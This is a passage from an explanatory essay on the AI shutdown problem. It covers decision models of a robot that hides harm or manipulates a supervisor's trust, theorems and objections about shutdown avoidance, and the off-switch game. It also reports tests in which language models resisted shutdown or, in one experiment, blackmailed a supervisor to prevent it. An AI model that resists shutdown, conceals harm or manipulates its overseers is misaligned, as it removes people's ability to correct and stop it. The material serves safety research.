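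As in the one-decision model, a higher r_off reduces what the robot gains by tampering with the switch, but it also makes shutdown a weaker deterrent. Under the original rewards, once r_off exceeds about 0.52, open harm yields more than acceptable conduct, so the threat of shutdown no longer deters it. Hidden harm still yields the most at that point, so the robot still has a reason to conceal harm.

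Some researchers propose deliberately designing an agent to seek shutdown. Martin and colleagues suggest that such an agent might destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself to a dangerous level. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops a similar idea, in which the AI's main goal is to be off and its secondary goal is to help people. The AI works inside an inner sandbox made weak by design, with an off switch just outside and a much stronger sandbox around both. A modestly capable AI can't reach the switch, so it does useful work, while one capable enough to be dangerous breaks out of the inner sandbox and switches itself off.

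Gunter and colleagues call a shutdown-seeking agent fairly safe but not very useful. The table shows why even "fairly safe" requires an easy and harmless way for the agent to turn itself off. Without one, it has a reason to provoke its supervisor. Conitzer warns that the AI might also do enormous damage while shutting itself down, create other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or delay while it arranges the world to suit its plan. People might also come to depend on it before it found a way to shut itself down. Training that rewards progress towards shutdown adds another risk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that an agent that confuses the value of such steps with reward itself may stay on to keep collecting that value.

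### What the state has to record about the human

All these calculations assume that the chance of a press depends only on the current state and the agent's action (the Markov property). A state that only counts spills may not satisfy this assumption. If the human's suspicion or mood also affects the press, the state has to record that too.

Suppose the supervisor starts out calm and never presses the off switch while calm. Each harmful step has a 0.1 chance of making her permanently suspicious. Once suspicious, she is certain to press the switch after the robot's next harmful step, but she doesn't press it if the robot behaves acceptably. The robot's reward is 1 for a harmful step and 0.6 for an acceptable one, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the off state is worth 0.

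A modeller who leaves out the human's mood might watch a robot that always does harm and count the presses. On average, the human becomes suspicious after ten harmful steps and presses after one more, so the modeller records a press probability of 1/11 for each harmful step. At that rate, harm is worth 10 to the robot and acceptable conduct is worth 60, so the modeller concludes that the threat of shutdown will deter the robot from harm.

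That conclusion is wrong if the robot can see her mood. It can then do harm while she is calm and behave acceptably as soon as she is suspicious. This policy is worth about 63.7. She never presses, so the record looks like one of good behaviour. If the robot can't see her mood, the problem is a POMDP, and the robot's best policy is to cause harm exactly once, while it knows she is calm, and behave acceptably from then on. The modeller therefore has to decide both what the state contains and how much of it the robot observes.

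A modeller can account for the effect of past events on the human's decision by putting the whole history into the state. Gunter and colleagues point out that an agent's memory can be included in this way, and the same method works for a human's memory. It does not cover a supervisor who responds to what the robot would do in situations that never arise, which a later section discusses. But the history soon becomes too long to plan with, so modellers look for a shorter summary.

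Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use trust as that summary. In their experiments, a robot clears three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table, and at each step a human can let it continue or move the object herself. They treat her trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7 that changes with the robot's successes and failures. They used data from 222 online participants to estimate how trust changes and how it affects the decision to intervene. A model with trust fitted the data somewhat better than one without it.

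They then compared two robots that always succeeded at picking things up. The robot whose model left out trust first reached for the wine glass, which carried the highest reward, and people often stopped it. The robot that tracked trust moved the bottles first and the glass last. Online, participants stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can than with the other robot. With a real robot and 20 participants, people stepped in 71% less often for the glass, and nobody stepped in for the can.

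Fewer interventions were an improvement here because the robot was competent and the participants underrated it. Chen and colleagues also calculated what the robot should do if it would probably drop the glass. It first tries the can to find out how much the human trusts it. If she lets it carry on, it deliberately fails with the bottles so that she will step in when it reaches for the glass. The robot raises or lowers her trust, whichever earns the team more reward.

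This is helpful as long as the robot and the human want the same thing. If the robot had the rewards in the three-course example, it would use the same planning method to build up her trust so that it could do harm without being stopped. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) makes the general point that a robot can exploit a person's trust if its objective differs from hers. Adding trust to the state makes the model more accurate, but it also lets the robot plan how to manipulate the human.

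The robot may also be unsure how strict its supervisor is, which makes the shutdown rate a hidden part of the state. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show how this uncertainty changes the discounting in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. If the robot knows that it faces a constant 1% risk of shutdown per step, its chance of still running after 500 steps is about 0.7%. If it knows only that the average risk is 1%, and spreads its belief over possible rates with an exponential distribution, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.01 × 500), or about 17%, because the supervisor may be lenient. Rewards in the distant future then count for much more, so the robot has more to gain from protecting them.

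The robot can learn about that hidden part by surviving. Suppose it starts out thinking its supervisor is equally likely to be watchful, pressing with probability 0.05 after each harmful step, or not watching at all. After 50 harmful steps without a press, it should put the chance that she is watchful at about 7%. Martin and colleagues prove a more extreme result for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but could not actually be run. Its estimate of the chance of death on the path it follows tends to zero, even if the real danger stays the same, because the only event that could correct the estimate is its own death. An agent that never takes the dangerous action gets no such evidence and may go on believing that the action would kill it. The threat of shutdown therefore weakens as a robot survives harmful steps, but it can keep deterring a robot that has never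 taken one.

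## How widely shutdown avoidance follows: theorems, objections and tests

In the examples so far, the robot protects its switch or provokes the human into pressing it because of rewards chosen for illustration. Researchers have since proved more general versions of the result for agents with no reward function, for most reward functions, and for most of the goals an agent could learn in training. Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about real systems from these proofs, and tests on language models settle only part of the disagreement.

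### Any preference about the press leads to interference

Thornley begins with an agent that has finished training, and leaves out the reward function. The agent has beliefs about what will follow from each action and preferences over the possible results. It has three actions, which differ in how likely the human is to press the button at the next step:

- **Prevent:** she presses with probability f.
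- **Leave:** she presses with probability g.
- **Cause:** she presses with probability h.

These probabilities are the agent's estimates, with 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. If she presses, the agent shuts down at once; otherwise it keeps running. The three actions change nothing else, so interference carries no penalty for now. In the one-decision model f was 0, g was 0.3 and h was 1, but the setting also covers an agent that can only lower the probability from 0.3 to 0.29.

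The theorem has six assumptions. For each one, Thornley also asks whether engineers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether that would stop the agent from interfering with the switch.

| Assumption | In plain words | Prospects for giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Whether the agent prefers X to Y doesn't depend on what else is available. | Some adjusted utility functions violate it, but Soares and colleagues found faults in them. |
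| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and judges its present actions accordingly. | An agent that can't think one step ahead is unlikely to be useful. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care, in itself, whether it tampered with the button. | Training could instil an aversion, but nobody can yet check how general or strong it is. |
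| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good results makes no difference. | It is hard to see how a violation would help. |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. | Again, it is hard to see how a violation would help. |
| Better Chances | An agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X. | Sensible action under uncertainty seems to require it. |

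Given these assumptions, an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers the pressed outcome will reliably choose Cause.

In the proof, the agent doesn't mind tampering in itself, so being off is equally good after Prevent, Leave or Cause, and the same holds for running. Only two results therefore matter, pressed and unpressed. By Backward Induction, the agent treats each action as a gamble between them. By Better Chances, it takes the gamble with the highest chance of the result it prefers. Since g lies between f and h, that gamble is never Leave.

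The averaging argument gave the same result in the one-decision model. Thornley derives it from preferences alone, without assuming that the agent maximises expected reward.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. A further theorem shows why such agents are rare, by adding the assumption of Completeness: for any two results, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly as good as each other. Suppose an agent discovers facts, running for either a short or a long time and finding between 0 and 5 facts. For runs of equal length, it prefers more facts. If it finds a short run with three facts exactly as good as a long run with two, then it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run, and must prefer that long run to a short run with two. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run. Of the 36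 possible pairs, at most 6 are ties, so the agent has a preference about being shut down in at least 30.

Thornley admits that the agent in this example is more precise than any real agent would be. A useful agent only needs to prefer more facts to fewer most of the time. Even so, the more finely it distinguishes between runs of the same length, the more often it will also care how long it runs.

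A third theorem, the source of the earlier example of the patient fact-discovering agent, drops the assumption that the agent gives up nothing by interfering. It also shows that being indifferent to shutdown does little to stop an agent from avoiding it. Suppose the agent is exactly indifferent between shutting down after the first step and continuing with some schedule of work. If it would give up 50 facts now for 101 later, it prefers the schedule with that trade to the original one, and therefore to shutting down, so it will give up 50 facts to stay on.

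Thornley later explored giving up one of these conditions, Completeness, by training agents to be neutral about how long they run. The paper itself finds no condition that engineers could clearly give up with acceptable consequences. The theorems don't apply to an agent that doesn't know about its shutdown button or can't affect it. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose preferences about shutdown, if it has any, make no difference.

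### Counting reward functions

Thornley's results predict that agents will interfere with shutdown, but not whether they will avoid it or cause it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) suggests that avoidance is more common. The paper fixes the MDP's states and transitions, varies the reward function, and identifies which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

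"Most" here means most of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to states. Suppose a robot can settle in one of four places: Off, the dock, the kitchen or the window. It can stay in any of them forever, but it can't leave Off. The places give rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 1 per step in some order, and the robot maximises its long-run average reward, so it settles wherever the reward is 10. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, 6 give Off the 10, and the robot avoids Off in the other 18.

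Turner and colleagues prove the general claim by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes Off the best place, exchanging Off's reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen better. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that doesn't, so at least half of the ways of rearranging any reward function favour staying on. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raise this bound to at least three-quarters for a toy MDP from the earlier paper, the same share as in the example here. They suggest that for the video game Pac-Man, perhaps one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

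The model doesn't penalise Off. The robot receives a reward there at every step, as it does in other states, and that reward need not be zero. For most reward functions, the robot avoids Off because it is one option among several and the robot can't leave it. The robot also tends not to stay forever in any other single spot, such as the exact centre of the kitchen, but it may pass through that spot on the way to others, which it can't do with Off.

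Turner and colleagues express the same idea as a measure of power, meaning an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, with R drawn from some distribution of reward functions, it is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V* is the value of the best policy for each reward function. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the robot can either stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

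The shutdown result covers agents that maximise average reward, which ignore how long it takes to reach a state. At the other extreme, an agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state's reward and gains nothing from keeping options open. The proof also assumes optimal policies and a finite MDP, and it counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. The paper notes in a footnote that some reward functions may be likelier than others, and adds in its discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

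### Extending the count to trained agents

Training is the obvious reason to doubt that a system's goal resembles one drawn at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept this but maintain that the counting argument still applies. They consider the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set.

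The set of goals that fit an agent's training can be large, because training covers only some states. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels that always had the coin at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit its training. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the trained agent enters a new state, in which one action shuts it down and the others lead to further new states. Take a training-compatible goal for which shutdown is best, such as one that gives a reward of 10 for Off and 0.05 per step at a dock where the robot can stay from the next step onwards. Krakovna and Kramar count Off's reward only once, since the run ends there. With γ = 0.99, staying at the dock is worth 100 times the reward for one step there, or 5, which is less than the 10 for shutdown.

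Swapping the two rewards makes the dock worth 1,000 and Off worth 0.05, so the robot avoids shutdown. The robot visited neither state during training, so the swapped rewards fit the training record exactly as well as the original ones.

If the robot can keep returning to n places and its discount factor γ is high enough, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those places turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore yields n different goals that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the robot to avoid shutdown. With nine such places, that is 90%. A higher γ can raise the share, because the swap then also works for places the robot can return to only less often.

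The argument depends on some details of the model, including the convention that the robot receives the reward for Off only once. If it received that reward at every step, as in Turner and colleagues' model, some swaps would fail to make avoiding shutdown the better option. Suppose the robot can visit the kitchen only every other step and receives no reward in between. Staying off forever is then worth 100 times the reward for Off, while repeatedly visiting the kitchen is worth about 50 times the reward for the kitchen. With rewards of 10 for Off and 8 for the kitchen, shutdown is worth 1,000 and the kitchen about 400. After the swap, shutdown is still worth more, at 800 compared with about 500.

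Another assumption is that rewards are never negative. If every state's reward is negative, a patient enough agent favours shutdown under every rearrangement, much as it did with the hidden zero in the previous section.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks one at random from the compatible set, and that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it saw in training. They list all of these as simplifications for later work to relax.

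### The missing human

In both of these counting arguments, the agent enters or avoids the shutdown state by its own action, as with self-shutdown in the one-decision model, and nobody presses a switch. The theorems count the reward functions that make running better than being off, meaning those for which R_act is larger than R_off.

To extend this to a human overseer, a modeller has to add a probability that the human presses the shutdown button and give the agent some influence over it. Thornley's theorem then implies that an agent that prefers to keep running will lower that probability when it can do so without giving anything up. Turner and colleagues take this step informally, writing that agents maximising average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible.

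The combined argument inherits the assumptions of both parts. It also inherits a gap from the counting models, in which rewards attach to states and no state records whether a person has asked the agent to stop. A reward function over those states can't distinguish an agent that knowingly disobeys a request to stop from one that is unaware of it.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad builds on this gap to criticise the use of the theorems as an answer to people who say we could simply switch a dangerous AI off. The situations that matter for that answer are those where the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe and somebody has asked it to stop.

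In Thorstad's enriched version of Thornley's setting, the human can speak before the agent chooses among its three actions, and a request changes what the agent believes. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10, being off is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −300. If an urgent request leads the agent to conclude that carrying on has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, then carrying on is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5, and the agent would rather be off. Thornley's theorem still holds, but it now implies that the agent will help bring about the button press.

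The calculation works only if disasters count in the robot's objective. If the objective counts only coffee delivered, and the robot still expects to deliver the coffee, the request doesn't change the value of carrying on, which stays at 10. The off-switch game in the next section makes this dependence exact.

An agent may also care about the request in its own right. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting until its owner tells it to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. Likewise, an agent that cares about people's wishes may be indifferent to tampering when nobody has objected but averse to it once somebody has. It then violates Thornley's assumption of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation when somebody has objected, which is when the assumption matters.

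Thornley answers, as in the table of assumptions, that nobody can yet verify such an aversion. Thorstad replies that engineers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop. That premise is much stronger than saying that agents won't always do what we want, since a dog can sometimes disobey its owner without being willing to kill them.

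Thorstad argues, against Krakovna and Kramar, that training constrains behaviour in new states. A person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time isn't more likely to steal it because there are many other bad things to do with it. Modern systems learn general features such as theft and danger, and apply them to new cases. If the random-choice assumption were right, a model that had learned to leave garden snakes alone would have learned nothing about albino ones.

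This objection seems right about the assumption as stated, and it seriously weakens the case for the figure n/(n + 1). But it doesn't settle what systems learn about shutdown in training. CoinRun shows that a system can keep relying on the wrong feature in a new situation, although the CoinRun agent was far simpler than a current language model.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a companion paper by Thorstad (2026), questions the use of state counts to predict what an agent will do. It replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either adding Dreamland is an easy solution to shutdown avoidance, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is just another way of being off, in which case the number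 of states was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

The example is plausible because modellers already differ about how many states represent shutdown. Gunter and colleagues use a set of "safe states" that the agent can't escape. In the four-place example, Off is best for a quarter of the assignments. If the robot could instead choose among ten off states and the same three places to run, shutdown would be best for 10 in 13 assignments.

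Thorstad also points out that an agent maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them. The rearrangements can show that an agent will probably avoid shutdown only if we know it could easily have ended up with one of them. Somebody who helps an old lady across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but the number of harmful alternatives doesn't make the helper's decency a matter of luck.

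Neither the theorems nor the objections settle how widely shutdown avoidance follows. To support a prediction, the counting theorems need a realistic estimate of which goals training produces, rather than a count that treats all goals alike. Thornley's theorem needs evidence that agents able to interfere with their switches won't care enough about what a request means. Thorstad's objections depend on agents reading a request as a warning and giving it enough weight when a lot is at stake. The enriched setting also lets the human speak first, so it doesn't cover an agent that acts earlier by withholding whatever would have made her object.

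Thornley and Thorstad are also partly answering different questions. Thornley asks whether an engineer can be sure an agent will leave its switch alone, and Thorstad asks whether the theorems are good evidence of a coming catastrophe. The answer to both is quite possibly no.

### Shutdown tests on language models

The theorems don't establish whether any existing system treats shutdown as a loss. *The Veto Variable* (2026), although favourable to them, calls this an open empirical question and cites Turner's own warning that trained policies don't necessarily optimise reward. Several groups have therefore tested language models by telling them to stop.

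The best-known test is in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026). According to Thorstad's account, thirteen models worked through a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

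The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown, which by the same account cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when they clarified that shutdown came before the task, and 2% when they instructed it that shutdown took priority over everything else. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, an earlier post about OpenAI's models, used similar, increasingly forceful wordings, from "please allow yourself to be shut down" to an order in capital letters.

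Schlatter and colleagues report in their abstract that some models interfered with the mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The highest rate Thorstad gives after any such instruction is 72%, so the 97% figure presumably comes from a different version of the instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, followed up in 2025. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when they explained to three leading models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they said the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace the model after its deletion.

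That last result is hard to explain by a drive to survive, which ought to make deletion a reason to resist. It fits better with a drive to complete the assigned task, which is what the researchers behind the original test suspect, according to ScienceAlert. The robot in the MDP also behaves this way, because it values being on only as a way to earn reward.

But the match is weaker evidence for the MDP than it looks. A prompt partly sets a language model's objective. "Solve these problems" resembles a reward for finishing with R_off at 0, and "allow the shutdown above all else" resembles a large increase in R_off, so resistance should fall under the MDP, as it did. Resistance should also fall if the models had merely been confused about which instruction took priority. The experiments don't show whether the models weighed two outcomes or misread their instructions.

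Thorstad adds that the test involved no significant harm, that it is one study of one task, and that the persistent resistance came mainly from Grok 4. The results for the other twelve models may be evidence against widespread resistance.

### ShutdownMod

A newer test covers many more situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), cut off a record of an agent's work at some point, insert a request to stop, and see what a model does next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and SWE-chat (developers' real conversations with coding agents). They tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 trials.

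The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request comes from its authorised operator. With this check available, models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In separate runs, the researchers removed the check. They also hid a stop request in files and query results that the agent read during its task. The agent should ignore such a request. The results on Terminal-Bench were as follows.

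| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

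Fable 5 went from always stopping to ignoring nearly a quarter of requests, although the unfinished work was worth the same to it in both conditions. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be doubt about who is asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the opposite weakness, because it usually stops no matter who asks. The probability of a button press alone can't represent this difference, so the decision process also needs a state that records where the request came from and what the agent knows about it.

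Doubt about whether the request was genuine doesn't explain every failure to stop, because 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. In one trial, Kimi K3 verified the request and then asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted its finished fix. A separate model sorted the agents' stated reasons and labelled 12% of failures on SWE-bench and about a quarter on SWE-chat as "the task comes first". Biyani and colleagues caution that these labels describe what the agents wrote and don't establish why they acted. On SWE-bench, the agents gave no justification in over half of the failures.

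Some of the patterns are what we would expect from the MDP. In all three sources, the failure rate was lowest when the agent was told that the requesting team had cancelled the task, and an agent with no task left has nothing to lose by stopping. A warning about the token budget, the limit on how much text the agent may process, sometimes had the reverse effect. Kimi K3 responded to one, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An MDP agent at risk of shutdown also favours earlier rewards.

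Other patterns fit less well. If discounting drives resistance, resistance should grow as the reward for finishing gets closer. On SWE-bench the failure rate rose from 0.3% early in the record to 1.2% at the end. On Terminal-Bench it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%, and on SWE-chat it barely changed.

An agent may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested than it would elsewhere. Biyani and colleagues used two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The average scores were 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat, the last being close to the 0.81 for records of genuine use. The low failure rates on SWE-chat are therefore somewhat more reassuring than those on SWE-bench.

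The larger limitation is that ShutdownMod tests agents only after the shutdown request has arrived. In the terms of the 2015 shutdown problem, it checks whether an agent stops after the button is pressed, but not whether the agent would prevent or cause the press. Biyani and colleagues say that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. They also tested only goals supplied in the prompt, and goals acquired in training might produce more resistance.

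There is less evidence about prevention. Thorstad describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 4 read fictional emails and learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. This blackmail is an example of Thornley's Prevent action. The experiment shows that a language model can behave this way in a scenario that encourages it, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

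A sharper test of the MDP would use the inequality from the one-decision model, under which an agent interferes only if doing so reduces its reward by less than p × (R_act − R_off). Researchers could put the shutdown mechanism within the agent's reach, as Schlatter and colleagues did, and then vary the value of the unfinished work, the chance of a shutdown and the reward lost by tampering. A planner's behaviour should change with all three. If the agent interfered out of a habit of finishing tasks, or because it misunderstood the instructions, there would be no particular reason to expect its behaviour to follow p × (R_act − R_off). ShutdownMod varies the wording and timing of the request but not how much the agent gains by finishing, so its low failure rates can't show which explanation is right.

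## The human as a second player with private knowledge

In the one-decision model, a press is simply bad luck for the robot, and no fixed pair of rewards makes leaving the switch alone strictly the best action unless interfering with it carries a penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get a different result in *The Off-Switch Game* by changing two assumptions. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing exactly what it is, and the human decides whether to press according to how good the robot's plan is for her.

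### Moves, payoffs and beliefs

Suppose the robot plans to fetch coffee from a café it has never tried. Let U be the plan's value to the human, where the robot being off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it, which is a probability for each value U might take. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she can't write down her utility function correctly, so the robot stays somewhat unsure whatever she tells it. She may also know something relevant that the robot doesn't, for example that the café has had a rat problem.

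The robot moves first. It can act without the human (by disabling the switch, for example), wait, or switch itself off, which are much the same choices as in the one-decision model. If it waits, it tells her the plan, and she either presses the switch or lets the plan go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff.

| Robot's action | If she would press | If she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
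| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

Her decision rule is a function π(U), the probability that she lets a plan worth U go ahead. Waiting is therefore worth the average of π(U) × U over the robot's belief, or E[πU] for short. The robot's best alternative is to act if the plan's average value is positive and to switch off if it is negative. The difference is the robot's incentive to wait:

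Δ = E[πU] − max{E[U], 0}

When Δ is positive, the robot expects strictly more from leaving its switch alone than from either alternative.

### What the human's knowledge adds

The formula shows why an agent in an ordinary MDP can replace an uncertain reward with its average. If the human lets every plan go ahead with the same probability q, waiting is worth E[qU] = q × E[U], so only the mean of U matters. If π varies with U, we can't take it outside the average, and the spread of U also matters.

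Suppose a robot's plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, so its average value is 7 − 6 = 1. The robot can wait for a human who knows the plan's actual value, U, and stops the plan only when it is bad. Or it can rely on a faulty fuse that cuts the power 30% of the time, regardless of the plan's value.

| Course | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
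| Wait for the human | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
| Leave it to the fuse | 0.7 × 1 | 0.7 |

The human and the fuse each stop the robot with probability 0.3, so a modeller who recorded only that probability would treat them the same. But the robot gains 6 by waiting for the human and loses 0.3 by leaving the fuse in place.

Covariance measures the difference between them. It is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, so it is positive if they tend to be high together:

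Cov(π, U) = E[(π − E[π]) × (U − E[U])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives Cov(π, U) = E[πU] − E[π]E[U], and therefore

E[πU] = E[π]E[U] + Cov(π, U)

In the example, E[π] is 0.7 and E[U] is 1 for both the human and the fuse, so the product is 0.7 for both. The covariance is 0 for the fuse and 0.7 × 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 21 = 6.3 for the human, which accounts for the whole difference between the fuse's 0.7 and the human's 7.

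Substituting this into the formula for Δ, for a plan with a positive average value, gives

Δ = Cov(π, U) − (1 − E[π]) × E[U]

The subtracted term is the loss the robot would expect from lightning, here 0.3 × 1. The one-decision model contains only that term, which is why the robot there never gains by leaving its switch alone. (A single-agent model can reproduce the covariance if U is a hidden part of the state and the press probability depends on it, as the next section explains.)

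The covariance must be with whatever the robot maximises. If that is some other quantity V, waiting is worth E[πV]. If the robot counts only cups delivered, and its supervisor presses for reasons unconnected with that number, the covariance is zero and she is no more useful to the robot than the fuse. Thorstad's argument that an agent would heed an urgent request to stop depends on the same condition.

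### A human who makes no mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the human rational if she lets the plan go ahead whenever U is at least 0 and presses whenever U is negative. Their Theorem 1 states that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than either alternative. If the robot also gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

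To prove this, split the plan's average value into two parts. Let G be the contribution of the good cases, which is the probability that U is positive multiplied by its average when positive. Let L be the size of the contribution of the bad cases. Acting is worth G − L, because the robot gets both. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a rational human is worth G, because she removes the bad cases and keeps the good ones. Waiting therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, so

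Δ = min{G, L}

Neither G nor L can be negative, which proves the first part. Both are positive if U could be either positive or negative, which proves the second part. In the coffee example, G is 7, L is 6 and Δ is 6.

The theorem holds even for a very confident robot, though the incentive may be tiny. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value in between equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 90% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 40.5, so the assistant should ask, though it gains only 0.5 by doing so.

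By Corollary 1, if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. If the robot knows that the plan is worth 10, then Δ = −10 × (1 − π), which is negative if there is any chance that she switches it off. If it knows that the plan is worth −5, then Δ = −5π, which is negative if there is any chance that she lets it go ahead. A robot that is certain of U can therefore do no better by waiting than by deciding for itself. The published formula swaps the cases for positive and negative U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the incentive to defer comes from the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants and her ability to choose accordingly.

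### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deference isn't always desirable. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it.

To study less extreme cases, they model a "noisily rational" human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The probability that she lets the plan go ahead is

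π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The number β measures how error-prone she is. She becomes rational as β approaches 0, and her choice approaches a fair coin toss as β grows without limit. The results for the plan worth +10 or −20 are below.

| β | Lets the +10 plan go ahead | Lets the −20 plan go ahead | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 7 |
| 5 | 88% | 2% | 6.06 |
| 20 | 62% | 27% | 2.74 |
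| 100 | 52% | 45% | 0.97 |

Acting immediately is worth 1, so the robot should wait unless β exceeds about 95. At that level of error, the human's decision is almost random, but the robot's own information only slightly favours acting, so even a weak signal from her is useful.

A more confident robot defers to her only if she makes far fewer mistakes. If the chance of the −20 outcome falls from 0.3 to 0.05, acting has an expected value of 8.5, and the robot stops waiting for her decision once β exceeds about 4.6. At that point she still approves 90% of good plans and catches almost 99% of bad ones, but the robot bypasses her because bad plans are rare and each good plan she blocks loses 10.

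Theorem 2 describes this trade-off for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a normal distribution, the covariance between π and U equals σ² × E[π′], where π′ is the slope of π, meaning how fast her probability of approval rises as the plan improves. The incentive is therefore

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. With μ = 10, σ = 20 and a rational human, she overrules the robot 31% of the time. The covariance is about 7.0 and the lightning loss about 3.1, which leaves an incentive of about 4.0. If σ falls to 5, she overrules it only 2% of the time and the incentive shrinks to about 0.04.

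The robot gains by waiting only if the average slope is positive, so the human must tend to approve better plans more often. For a noisily rational human, the average slope equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. This is small if β is large, because her decisions then depend little on U. It is also small if she almost always gives the same answer, since the robot learns little by asking someone who presses the button every time.

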